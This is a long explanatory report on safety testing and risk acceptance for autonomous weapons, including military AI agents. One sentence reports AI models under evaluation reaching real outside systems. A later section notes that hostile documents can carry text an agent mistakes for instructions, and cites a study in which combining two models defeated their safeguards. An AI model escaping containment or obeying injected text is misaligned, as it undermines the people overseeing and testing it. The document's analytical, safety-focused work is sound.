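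The gun could have the same fault if its label for an object flickered between "hostile" and "unknown". Engineers could hold the label steady until the evidence had clearly changed, but a two-second delay would use up a quarter of the operator's time. Larwood and his co-authors illustrate their method with one made-up case, so there is little evidence yet that it finds hazards an experienced team would miss. Trying it needs few resources, though, because a team can do it on paper before anyone builds the gun.

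### Rating severity and probability

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, is the American military's standard method for rating hazards. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the amended version as current. A 2024 presentation to the National Defense Industrial Association reported 62 gaps in edition E and described plans for an edition F.

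The standard has four levels of severity. A *catastrophic* accident could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A *critical* one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. *Marginal* accidents cost someone at least one day's work, and *negligible* ones do not. Testers combine the severity with a probability to get one of four levels of risk. This is the matrix as edition E first set it out:

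| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If the team thinks the turning turret will occasionally crush a technician's hand, the risk is serious. The risk is also serious if the team thinks a stray round could kill someone on a nearby road but considers this remote.

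A sixth level of probability, "eliminated", removes a hazard from the matrix, but it applies only if the hazard no longer exists. If there is no ammunition on the site, the hazard of a gun shooting someone is eliminated. A rule against loading the gun does not eliminate it, because someone can break the rule.

The probability column is the weak point. Under the standard, measured rates are preferable to verbal descriptions, but a new weapon has few measurements. "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million, and the base would need about three million trials without the fault to show that by testing alone. A team that rates a fault in new recognition software as improbable is therefore relying on an engineering argument or a guess.

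Engineers grade software by how much independent control it has over dangerous functions. This grade and the severity of a possible accident determine how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software.

### Safeguards and the monitor that takes over

The Department of Defense standard ranks safeguards by how well they work. Removing the hazard is best, then changing the design to reduce it, then adding safety devices, then adding warnings. Procedures, training and protective clothing come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone where an accident could be critical or catastrophic.

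This ranking matters for the gun because the operator's veto depends heavily on training. The trial is meant to test whether the veto works, so the people on the range need protection that works even if the veto fails.

Runtime assurance can provide some of it. An independent monitor watches a complex system and takes over when it comes too close to a fixed limit. To keep the gun from pointing towards the town, it would work like this:

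1. The **complex controller**, here the gun's targeting software, decides where to point the barrel.
2. The **monitor** reads the barrel's angle and speed from its own sensors, and calculates where the barrel would stop if the brake came on now.
3. The **switching rule** compares that stopping point with the edge of the forbidden sector. The software stays in control if the barrel would stop short of the edge. Otherwise the monitor takes over.
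4. The **simple backup** cuts the firing circuit and applies the brake. The gun then stays still until a person has checked it.

The monitor has to act early enough for the brake to work. If the barrel turns at speed v, the monitor and brake take time t to react, and the brake slows the barrel at rate a, the barrel needs this much room:

stopping angle = vt + v² / 2a

At 60 degrees per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 120 degrees per second squared, the barrel needs 6 + 15 = 21 degrees to stop. At 20 degrees per second, it needs less than 4. A monitor that measured the barrel's position but not its speed would have to brake 21 degrees early every time, and the gun could not cover a large part of the sky that it could otherwise defend safely.

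The monitor does so little that engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the targeting software. It also remains useful when they update that software, provided the update doesn't change the monitor. This is probably its main advantage on a programme that rewrites its software overnight, as the X-62A's did.

But the monitor can only enforce a limit that it can measure, and it is easier to measure an angle than to tell whether a target is friendly. A monitor meant to stop the gun from shooting at helicopters would have to recognise helicopters, and against a low sun it might make the same mistakes as the software it was supervising.

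The backup itself also has to be safe. Stopping can work for a gun or a truck, but an aircraft that stopped would fall. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, safety is harder to achieve when developers add monitors late instead of building them in from the start.

### Range limits and stop devices

The oldest protection is keeping people at a distance. Range staff calculate how far rounds, fragments and a drone with a failed engine could travel, add a margin, and close that area to people. Software on each target drone can keep it inside a boundary called a geofence.

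If a drone crosses the boundary anyway, a flight termination system can cut its engine. This separate device on the drone acts on a radio command from the range officer, and can also act by itself if it loses contact with the range. The drone then falls, so the ground below has to be empty.

Dummy rounds suit early runs because they have no propellant and cannot leave the barrel. Practice rounds labeled "inert" contain no explosive, but they do contain propellant, and the solid metal they fire can still kill. In crewed tests, a safety pilot can take over, as on the X-62A.

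Testers often combine two safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Suppose a target drone has a 1 in 50 chance of leaving the permitted area on any run, and the stop device fails 1 time in 200. If the failures are independent, the chance that a drone leaves and nothing stops it is

1/50 × 1/200 = 1/10,000 per run.

Over 300 runs, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent. The base should expect about six departures during the trial, so the stop device will probably have to work several times. By the zero-failure rule, it would take about 600 activations without a failure to support the 1 in 200 figure with 95 per cent confidence.

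### One fault that defeats both safeguards

Suppose the drone's geofence and its automatic stop device both get their position from the same satellite receiver. If the receiver is wrong by two kilometres, that single fault lets the drone fly out of the area and also keeps the stop device from acting, because the device calculates that the drone is still inside.

If this fault causes one departure in ten, the chance of an unstopped departure on each run is

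(0.1 × 0.02 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.02 × 0.005) = 0.00209,

or about 1 in 480. Over 300 runs, that comes to 47 per cent instead of 3. A better stop device would hardly help. Even if it never failed for any other reason, the risk would still be about 45 per cent.

Even if the shared fault causes only one departure in a hundred, the risk over 300 runs is about 9 per cent, three times the original estimate. Separate tests of the drone and the stop device might never reveal the problem, because both would pass whenever the receiver worked.

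A ground radar that tracks the drone independently would remove this fault, since the range officer could see the drone leave and send the command. So would giving the drone only enough fuel to reach the edge of the cleared area. A trial with jamming needs special care because the testers are deliberately causing the fault. If they jam satellite navigation, a stop device that relies on it may fail on every run, and if they jam the radio frequencies that carry the range officer's command, it may not arrive either.

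### Who accepts the remaining risk

Someone has to accept the remaining risk before the test exposes people to it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering weapons and other systems, the level of risk determines who that is:

| Risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| High | The acquisition chief of the armed service concerned, or of the whole department |
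| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Medium or low | The manager of the programme |

The Air Force renamed its program executive officers in July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*.

For high and serious risks, a user representative also has to agree. When a weapon enters service, this person represents its future users, but in a test the role goes to the command responsible for the people, equipment and surroundings at risk. According to slides from an Air Force briefing (NDIA, 2015), the representative should be a peer of the official who accepts the risk, for example one general facing another. This is a sensible protection because a captain whose soldiers were in danger would find it hard to refuse a general who wanted the test.

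The risk rating depends a good deal on whether the team measures the chance of an accident per run or over the whole series. The standard requires programmes to record any numerical definitions of probability they use. Suppose this one defines "remote" as between one in a million and 1 in 1,000, and "probable" as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. If the chance that the team fails to stop a drone that could kill someone is 1 in 10,000 per run, the risk is remote and rated serious. Over all 300 runs, the chance is 3 per cent, so the risk is probable and rated high, and the decision moves up to the service's acquisition chief. Counting the whole series is fairer, since the townspeople will live beside all 300 runs.

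Acceptance also covers only a specified configuration of hardware and software. If engineers change the gun's software after run 120, they should ask before run 121 whether the earlier acceptance still applies.

### Soldiers as research subjects

A general who accepts a risk on behalf of soldiers has not obtained their consent. This matters when the trial studies the soldiers themselves, such as by keeping crews awake for 24 hours to see how often they fail to notice that the machine's proposal is wrong.

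In the United States, an independent board must normally review the risks of research on people, and participants must agree to take part after learning those risks. The Department of War (DoW) lists its own instruction on protecting human subjects as last amended in July 2025. Not every military test counts as research. A trial that only checks whether one gun meets its specification may fall outside the rules, even though its crews can get just as tired and frightened.

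The base should give soldiers similar protection in either case. They may find it hard to refuse their own commander, so someone outside their chain of command should ask them to take part. They also need to know that refusing will not harm their careers. Testers can keep the timing of planted errors secret, but they should not hide a physical danger. If they keep a crew awake all night, they should arrange for someone else to drive the crew home.

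### Running the test and stopping it

On the day, the range officer should have a written list of reasons to stop. It is hard to call off an expensive trial with visitors watching, and much easier if the decision was made a week earlier. For the gun, the list might include:

- Someone enters the cleared area, or the range loses contact with an aircraft nearby.
- Two independent systems disagree by more than 50 metres about where a drone is.
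- The barrel moves in a way that nobody can explain.
- The monitor takes over twice for the same reason.
- The software version is not the one in the risk decision.

Anyone on the range, including the most junior soldier, should be able to stop the test. Before restarting, the team has to find out why it stopped, and if they discover a new hazard, someone has to rate and accept that hazard too.

The list should leave out failures that the trial exists to measure. If an operator misses a wrong proposal while the gun is unloaded, the testers should record the error and carry on. They also have to decide beforehand how to count interrupted runs. If the range officer releases the switch just before the gun would have fired on a simulated helicopter, nobody gets hurt, but the gun and its crew have still failed. Leaving such runs out would remove many of the worst results and make the weapon look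 safer than it is.

### Accidents in South Africa and California

In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a live exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports speculated about a computer fault, and the accident became a popular example of a robot weapon going wrong. South Africa's military inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure instead.

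If the inquiry was right, better targeting software might not have helped, and a monitor that relied on the gun's own machinery to stop the barrel might not have either. Keeping soldiers out of every direction the gun could physically point would protect them from both software and mechanical faults.

Two accidents with US Navy drone boats in 2025 did much less harm. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a test off California in which one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit it from the side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained and verified videos of the collision. Weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers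 got him out, and he declined medical attention.

The causes are less certain. One unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The pause does not establish that the software was at fault, and L3Harris defended its product's safety.

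A hazard analysis can easily leave out the routine parts of a trial. Planners naturally think about boats moving at full speed, but this captain was in danger during a tow. For the base's gun, the equivalent tasks are loading, clearing a jam and collecting crashed drones. STPA would include them if the team added the recovery crew to its diagram and asked who can stop the machine from starting while the crew is working on it.

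The Navy kept using one of the boat types involved, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft. In July 2026 the craft took part in its first live-fire exercise, which sank an empty former warship off Hawaii, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). A ship with nobody on board is a good target for a first attempt, but hitting one gives little evidence about how operators would tell an enemy ship from a ferry.

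Tests of software alone need containment too, since AI companies disclosed in July 2026 that models under evaluation had reached real outside systems.

### Learning from cheap failures

The Department of Defense guidebook criticises two habits that make accidents like these more likely. In "fly-fix-fly" testing, engineers correct safety faults only after the faults have caused a failure. A "fail fast" culture, which the guidebook associates with impatience, can produce fragile systems that fail in dangerous ways. The concern is justified, since accidents with the department's systems kill several people every year, even with highly trained operators.

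Defenders of quick testing can reasonably answer that analysis finds only the hazards somebody thinks of. The guidebook itself says testers may often have to start before they understand every safety issue. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said after the boat accidents that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and couldn't do. It can learn some of that by letting empty boats fail, which is easier when the boats are cheap. A typical Ukrainian drone boat costs about $250,000, according to Reuters, while an American one can cost a few million.

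Both sides are right about different failures. A collision between two empty boats in a cleared area can reveal a software fault with little harm. The same fault is much more serious if one of the boats is towing or carrying someone. The captain of the support boat was unhurt, but that was partly luck. Testers should therefore judge a failure by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, not by what it did last time.

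Failing fast is also poor at finding rare faults. In the target drone example, the base has a 97 per cent chance of completing all 300 runs without an unstopped departure. A team that waited for this failure before fixing anything would very likely declare the trial a success and leave the fault in place. The base can find common problems by letting drones crash into the sand, but it has to look for the rare and deadly ones through analysis.

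If a company expects to lose a contract over a contained failure such as a dented hull, it has a reason to propose easier tests. The base can reduce this temptation by rewarding companies that report failures promptly and penalizing only those that hide a failure or repeat a dangerous test without finding the cause.

### What each safeguard takes out of the test

Nearly every safeguard makes the trial less like combat. Testers can often recover part of what they lose with another test.

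| Safeguard | What the trial loses | How to recover some of it |
|---|---|---|
| Range officer's hold-to-fire switch | The gun no longer fires by default when the operator does nothing | Hide the switch from the operator and record when the gun would have fired |
| Geographic limits | Drones come only from permitted directions, and crews learn where to look | Simulate attacks from the other directions |
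| Flight termination | The range must keep a clear radio link, so jamming cannot be total | Jam the gun's equipment separately, through cables or in a shielded room |
| Inert rounds | Recoil, smoke, noise and some of the fear | Fire live rounds in separate runs with no crewed aircraft nearby |
| Safety pilot | A second alert person corrects mistakes that a lone operator would miss | Count every takeover as a failure of the system under test |
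| Informed consent | Crews are willing and forewarned | Run long sessions in which crews know that errors may come, but not when |

The runtime monitor is different if it stays on the gun after the trial, because it is then part of the weapon and testing without it would be less realistic. If someone removes it before the gun goes into service, perhaps because it costs too much or stops the barrel too often, the trial results would describe a different gun from the one the base uses.

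## Deciding to field a system that is not fully understood

When the live trials end, someone has to decide whether the base should use the gun, even though testers have not tried every condition. In an example from the Department of Defense guidebook, commanders urgently want an autonomous system for a coming operation, but testers have not covered some of the conditions expected there, and the system has already behaved in unintended ways several times. Using it immediately could still save lives. The guidebook leaves open whether that would be ethical. It also gives no figures for how many people a delay or the system might kill, and the decision depends heavily on both numbers.

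### The harm of waiting and the harm of fielding

Suppose the base can start using its gun now or wait three months for more tests. With its present defences, it expects drones to kill ten people in that time, and it estimates that the gun would save six of them. Friendly helicopters make about 360 approaches in three months, each with five people on board. For simplicity, assume that everyone on board dies if the gun fires. If the gun and its crew fire on a share p of the helicopters, then

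expected helicopter deaths = 360 × p × 5 = 1,800p

Using the gun saves more people than it kills if 1,800p is less than 6, where p is the failure rate. The break-even rate is therefore about 0.33 per cent, or one helicopter in 300. The true rate is unknown, but the base's trials give an upper bound. The table shows how many people on helicopters would die if the true rate were as high as that bound.

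| Evidence from trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected helicopter deaths at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 independent trials, no failures | 0.1% | 2 |
| 600 independent trials, no failures | 0.5% | 9 |
| 600 independent trials, two failures | 1.05% | 19 |
| 600 trials by 20 crews with a correlation of 0.1, no failures | 1.9% | 35 |
| 20 independent trials since the last software fix, no failures | 14% | 250 |

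Deaths stay below six only with the evidence in the top row. The row with two failures is closest to the guidebook's example, because that system had already misbehaved. Any base would stop using the gun before it caused 250 deaths, so a rule for withdrawing it is very important.

The upper bound is higher than a best estimate would be. One of the expected rates given earlier for 600 clean trials is 0.17 per cent, at which the gun would cause three helicopter deaths. A commander who relies on the estimate will field the gun, while one who relies on the bound will wait. They agree on the evidence but disagree about how much to guard against the gun being worse than it looks.

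The figure of six lives saved is uncertain too, probably more so than the failure rate, because the enemy decides how many drones to send. If the gun saved only two people, the break-even rate would fall to 0.11 per cent. Using a cautious bound for the gun's failures and a hopeful guess for its benefits, or the other way round, would bias the comparison.

The base could also choose a delay shorter than three months. It needs about 900 independent trials without a failure to bring the bound down to the break-even rate. If it already has 600, the other 300 would take about 50 hours of range time at ten minutes each. A two-week delay to run them would mean about one expected death, which may be justified. A three-month delay would mean six, and the base would learn nothing from it if nobody ran the missing trials.

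Changing how the base uses the gun can help more than testing it. Suppose nine out of ten helicopters are on the flight schedule, and the gun needs the operator's approval to fire whenever one of them is due. Assume this prevents all shots at scheduled helicopters but reduces the gun's benefit by a tenth. The gun now saves 5.4 people, and only 36 unannounced approaches remain, so the break-even rate rises to 3 per cent. Even the 600 clean trials by 20 crews would then be enough. However, the rule works only if the crew receives the schedule and reads it correctly, and the crew of the Vincennes misread theirs.

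Adding up deaths treats them all alike, which not everyone would accept. A commander may think it worse for the base to kill its own wounded than to fail to stop an enemy drone. Counting each helicopter death twice would halve the break-even rate. People in the nearby town get little protection from the gun and could be hit by its stray rounds. They could reasonably object to a calculation that offsets deaths in the town against soldiers' lives saved.

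These figures cover only the conditions tested in the trials. Under any other conditions, the base has to restrict the gun's use or admit that it is guessing.

### A short assurance case

An assurance case is a written justification for believing that a system is acceptable for a particular use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and an argument. The claims specify what must be true, the evidence is what people have observed, and the argument explains why the test results should hold in service. Without the argument, a large set of results can look convincing even if the tests had little to do with actual use.

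The Department of Defense guidebook recommends breaking a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support. It also recommends listing "defeaters", possibilities that would undermine a claim if true.

"The gun is safe" is far too broad a claim for the base. A narrower one would be:

*For the next 90 days, in daylight with the sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon, with software version 7 and no more than two proposals on the screen, trained crews will let the gun fire on fewer than 1 in 100 friendly helicopters that approach unannounced.*

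Outside those conditions, the gun would need an operator's approval to fire. The case for the claim might look like this:

| Evidence | Why it should hold in service | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 40 crews completed 30 trials each without a failure, for an upper bound just under 1% | The crews came from the unit that will operate the gun and used the real display and clock | Crews paid more attention because they knew it was a test |
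| In six months of silent operation, the software wrongly proposed helicopters only when the sun was low | The sensors watched the same sky that the gun will defend | The enemy starts jamming identification signals |
| The gun refuses to start with any software other than version 7 | Version 7 is the version that the crews used in the trials | Someone changes the display or a sensor without changing the version number |

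The weakest step in the argument is inferring how crews will perform on duty from how they performed in a trial. If the base's crews changed as much as Avery did in the earlier example, they would miss 59 per cent of wrong proposals on duty instead of 10 per cent. The bound on the failure rate would then rise from about 1 per cent to 5.7 per cent, above the 3 per cent break-even rate.

The base can address this weakness by making the crews' catch rate a condition for using the gun. If crews on duty catch 70 per cent of wrong proposals, the bound is about 2.9 per cent, just inside the limit. Testers can keep measuring the catch rate with planted errors, and the commander can suspend the gun's automatic mode if the rate falls below 70 per cent.

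The guidebook warns that assurance cases take a lot of time and that it is hard to calculate how much confidence a whole case deserves. The people who write a case usually want the system approved, so the base should ask someone with no stake in the gun to look for more defeaters.

### Testing AI agents for command

An assurance case is harder to write when the system chooses its own steps, as AI agents do. An agent is an AI model connected to memory and tools, such as databases, that works through a task over many steps. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

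Richard and colleagues cite this promise as a reason to examine what existing tests can prove about such systems. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and looked for the assumptions behind each one. They found eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken, and proposed ten narrower claims that testers might still be able to support.

| What existing tests assume | What an agent can do instead | Narrower claims |
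|---|---|---|
| Testers can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections in advance (three assumptions) | Choose its own sources and steps, and gain new tools after approval | The agent has a limited role, testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good-looking answer, and software checks dangerous actions against fixed rules (three claims) |
| Trials are repeatable, results stay valid and the goal stays fixed (three assumptions) | Take a different path each time, build up memories and reorder its priorities | Testers can tell a real change from random variation, find its cause, and correct it in time (three claims) |
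| Parts that work separately will behave predictably together (one assumption) | Pass free-form text to other agents, which may misread it | Testers can measure the whole assembly, observe messages between agents, trace failures to their source and detect new behaviour (four claims) |
| A person can understand the system and step in (one assumption) | Act too fast, or change too much, for the person to follow | None |

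One of their invented scenarios illustrates the first row. An agent proposes reassigning two military units. The first proposal moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and the second removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Testers usually sort cases into categories and try one from each, and both proposals belong in the category "reassign a unit". A team that tested only the maintenance proposal would approve the category without seeing the dangerous case.

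For the third row, they cite an experiment on combining two AI models. Each model complied with a malicious user less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone, but a user who combined the two got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time. The experiment didn't involve a military system, but it shows why approving each of Agent Network's agents separately would not be enough to approve the whole network.

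Richard and colleagues reached their conclusions mainly by reasoning from documents about how agents work, not by testing agents in a headquarters. Secret programmes may have solved some of these problems, and many of the new methods the study suggests are unproven. Its findings are therefore not evidence that Agent Network is unsafe, but they do suggest that current tests cannot support a claim such as "Agent Network helps commanders make good decisions." Testers would have a much better chance of supporting a narrower claim, such as "the agents read only these nine databases, propose only supply movements, and cannot send an order."

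### How test results go out of date

An agent with a memory can start to behave differently even if nobody changes its software, because what it has stored affects what it does next. The usual way armies test systems therefore works poorly for such an agent. They freeze the software, give it a version number and test again when the number changes, on the assumption that test results stay valid until somebody changes the system.

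In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group. When the watch changes, the new officer takes over that picture, which mixes what the sensors observed with what the agent inferred. If the agent concluded on Monday that a contact was a fishing boat, an officer who reads "fishing boat" on Thursday may not know that nobody has seen the vessel. The agent now works from information it didn't have during testing, but its version number is the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

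Clearing the memory every night would keep the system closer to the version testers approved, but it would also remove much of the reason for giving it a memory. Tools cause a similar problem. An agent tested with three databases may behave differently when given a fourth, either because the fourth contains errors or because the agent stops consulting one of the others. A hostile document can also contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction.

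Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, including its memory, and giving it a sample of the inputs that the system in service receives. Suppose the frozen copy recommends moving a unit in 7 out of 10 runs, and the system in service recommends it in 4 out of 10. Chance could easily explain that difference, but it would be very unlikely to explain a difference of 70 to 40 out of 100. Testers have to measure how much each system varies from run to run before they can tell whether the system in service has changed. A change isn't necessarily a fault, since the system may have learned something true.

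Correcting a false memory can also be difficult. If an officer learns that the "fishing boat" is a warship, deleting the original entry isn't enough when other agents have already copied it into summaries and plans. A useful test of Agent Network would be to plant a false report, let the agents work with it for a day, retract it and measure how long it continues to affect their recommendations.

### The missing evidence on supervision

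Richard and colleagues give two reasons why none of the ten claims covers human supervision. First, supervision depends on both the operator and the system, so studying it requires experiments on people, which their review of testing practices did not include. Second, judging whether operators trust a system the right amount requires knowing how well it performs, which is hard to establish for a system that keeps changing.

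They call this the largest gap. They say that until someone sets criteria for adequate supervision, the promise of human oversight depends on an operator being present rather than on evidence that the operator is supervising. Approval rates don't provide that evidence. If officers accept 99 per cent of an agent's recommendations, the agent may be very good, or the officers may have stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them.

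Their second reason seems right for judging trust over months, but some tests don't need to wait. Testers could freeze Agent Network for a week and see how many planted faults its officers catch. The results would apply only to that week's version, but they would show whether supervision worked at least once under known conditions. If officers missed most of the faults in a frozen system, it would be hard to believe they could supervise a changing one.

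### Release with limits

Between fielding a system everywhere and keeping it in storage, an armed force can release it under conditions. For the base's gun, the conditions might be:

- **Place.** The gun stays at this base, and its barrel cannot turn towards the town. A convoy would be a new use.
- **Targets.** It may fire without approval only at small drones below a set altitude, never at anything with a crew.
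- **Expiry.** Permission ends after 90 days, or earlier if the software changes, the enemy starts jamming, or helicopters begin using a new route.
- **Monitoring.** The gun records every proposal, veto and shot, and someone outside the crew reviews the records each week.
- **Near misses.** A wrong proposal that the operator catches counts as a warning, even though nobody got hurt.
- **Withdrawal.** A named officer must switch off automatic firing when the warnings reach an agreed number.

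The permission has to end unless someone renews it. If it continues until someone objects, a busy headquarters will probably let it run.

A withdrawal rule can change the fielding decision. Suppose the base thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the gun fails on 0.05 per cent of approaches, and a 20 per cent chance that some untested feature of the site raises this to 5 per cent. The average failure rate is then 1.04 per cent. Over 360 approaches, the base would expect about 19 helicopter deaths against six lives saved. It should therefore not field the gun without a way to withdraw it.

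If the base withdraws the gun after the first shooting, a bad gun kills five people but stays in service for only about 20 approaches. A good gun will probably stay in service for the full three months. Averaged over both possibilities, fielding the gun now saves more people (about 4.5) than it kills (about 1.7).

That rule withdraws the gun only after a helicopter full of people has been shot down. Near misses, in which the operator catches a wrong proposal, can give a warning before anyone dies. If operators catch nine out of ten wrong proposals, the bad gun must be proposing helicopters as targets on half of their approaches. Suppose the base also withdraws the gun after three near misses within 50 approaches. The bad gun will usually produce three wrong proposals within about six approaches, and there is a 27 per cent chance that the operator misses at least one of them. The expected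 deaths from a bad gun fall from five to about 1.4. A good gun would reach the limit by chance in fewer than one in 20 three-month deployments.

The records should come from the gun as well as its crew, because soldiers who think the gun keeps them alive have a strong reason not to report a near miss if reporting it could get the gun withdrawn.

A paper from the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, proposes "iterative assessment" for military AI. Assessors would review a system repeatedly as people develop and use it, instead of approving it once before fielding. Many of the worst failures are too rare to show up in earlier trials, so the Department of Defense guidebook also provides for continued testing after fielding, including by teams that try to make the system fail.

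The main objection to repeated assessment is that it takes up scarce testers and can interrupt operations. The base can limit this by agreeing in advance which changes need which tests. American regulators already let makers of medical devices get planned changes approved in advance. A new screen colour might need an hour with two crews, while retrained recognition software would need the full set of trials. Repeated assessment could also make it too easy to field a weak system now and promise to examine it later. That promise is credible only if the later tests are already paid for and permission to use the system ends if they don't take place.

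### One fault in every copy

Paul Scharre has pointed out that autonomous systems can fail together, because weapons with the same software share the same faults, whereas people make different mistakes at different times. Suppose 100 bases each face the same unusual situation, in which a mistake would destroy a helicopter. If each crew independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong, about one base will lose a helicopter. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance that their shared software gets it wrong, there will usually be no losses, but occasionally all 100 bases will lose one. The average loss is the same, but no air force could easily absorb the loss of 100 helicopters at once.

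An enemy makes this worse, because a trick that works on one gun will work on all of them. Richard and colleagues add that products from different companies may share a weakness if the companies built them on the same AI model, so buying from several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to.

Armed forces can limit the damage by releasing updates in stages. Suppose an update makes the gun fire on 1 in 200 helicopters, and engineers need three days to find and stop the problem after the first report. With 100 bases and four approaches a day at each, the guns would shoot down about six more helicopters in those three days. If only five bases had the update, the expected number would be 0.3. But when the update fixes a weakness that the enemy is already using, staged release leaves the other 95 bases exposed while the first five try the update.

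### Combat as a testing ground

Ukraine has gone further than most countries in using combat to test equipment. Its government-backed defence technology organisation, Brave1, supports Ukrainian developers and connects them with military units, so a company whose drone fails against a new jammer can quickly hear from the operators and send a changed version. In July 2025, Brave1 opened a programme called Test in Ukraine to foreign companies. They can ship their equipment, train Ukrainian troops online and receive reports on how it performed, according to a Reuters interview with Brave1's Artem Moroz.

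Developers learn things at the front that they would have trouble learning on a test range. They have to deal with real jamming, bad weather, and an enemy that changes tactics after losing equipment. Soldiers also find out whether they can repair a machine in the dark with cold hands. Ukraine gets access to weapons it might otherwise wait years for, and with Russia attacking every day, delay is obviously harmful. A Ukrainian commander could sensibly accept a much higher failure rate than a commander in peacetime.

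The risk of fielding a system that is not fully understood falls mainly on people who don't work for its developer. If a foreign company's prototype fails in Ukraine, the company may lose the prototype and some money, but the Ukrainian soldier relying on it may be killed. Civilians near the front have no say in which weapons arrive. Soldiers may still want the equipment, but the company should tell them what it has not tested.

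Combat also produces poor measurements. Suppose a company receives 40 videos of its drone hitting vehicles. If soldiers launched 50 drones, the hit rate is 80 per cent, but if they launched 400, it is 10 per cent. A drone that never comes back may have run out of battery, lost its way in jamming or attacked the wrong thing, and often nobody can tell which. Ukrainian units can also earn points for strikes they confirm on video and exchange them for more equipment, which gives them much more reason to document hits than misses.

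Records of human control are even harder to get from combat. A video of an explosion doesn't show whether the operator checked the target, how long they had to decide, or how often they refused a bad recommendation. Testers could get some of this information by fitting the control station with a recorder, logging every launch and reviewing a random sample of missions, including failed ones. Even those records would be weak evidence of how well operators would control the weapon at a base next to a civilian airport. A buyer told that a gun is "combat-proven" should ask how many friendly aircraft were nearby when it fired.

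### Treating delay as a risk

The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 takes the harm of waiting into account in the approval process. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memorandum covers military bases, critical infrastructure and other sites in the United States. According to a Department of War press release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, a requester must notify the Secretary's office if an approval authority has not acted within 30 days, and legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

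There are good reasons for this. Officials have an incentive to delay approval, because they may face an inquiry if a gun they approve later shoots down a helicopter, but probably won't if a drone gets through while a request is waiting. People also learn little from repeating an identical review. The DoD Inspector General seems worried about the threat to American bases too, judging by the title of its *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). The department says the memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

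But the risk of delay varies widely from place to place. Drones over American bases have mostly raised fears of spying, whereas the base in the earlier example expected to lose ten people in three months. If a three-month delay were expected to cause only 0.1 deaths and helicopter traffic stayed the same, the break-even failure rate would be 1 in 18,000. The base would need about 54,000 failure-free, independent trials to support a rate that low. Jammers and passive sensors are less likely to kill anyone and need far less evidence, so the same approach to delay cannot suit all counter-drone equipment.

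The rules on sharing results also need care. ExecutiveGov reports that approvers must use test results from other services or agencies to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat. But the same drone can threaten a desert outpost and a base beside a hospital, and the danger from firing at it is very different in each place. In March 2026, the counter-drone task force behind this effort, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, adopted standard testing guidelines that should make results easier to compare, but trials without helicopters still cannot show how a system will perform around them.

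ExecutiveGov also reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. Neither account of the memorandum mentions a similar rule for approvals. If approvers have to explain only their refusals, some will approve doubtful requests to avoid the trouble. The department could correct this by requiring each approval to list the untested conditions and the date it expires.

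Hegseth reissued the September memorandum on 5 November with changes to how lawyers take part (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The new copy no longer mentions a deputy general counsel for the unmanned-systems programmes or that deputy's role in helping to coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser. Officials still have to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes.

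### Fewer independent testers

The department had already cut staff at the office best placed to question hurried test results. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the weapons programmes would oversee realistic tests and report the results. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to about 45.

He said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Supporters can point out that the armed services have their own operational test organisations, so weapons would still be tested if the central office were smaller. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless. Critics worry that the services want their own weapons to succeed, and that a small office will have to accept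 more of their reports without checking them.

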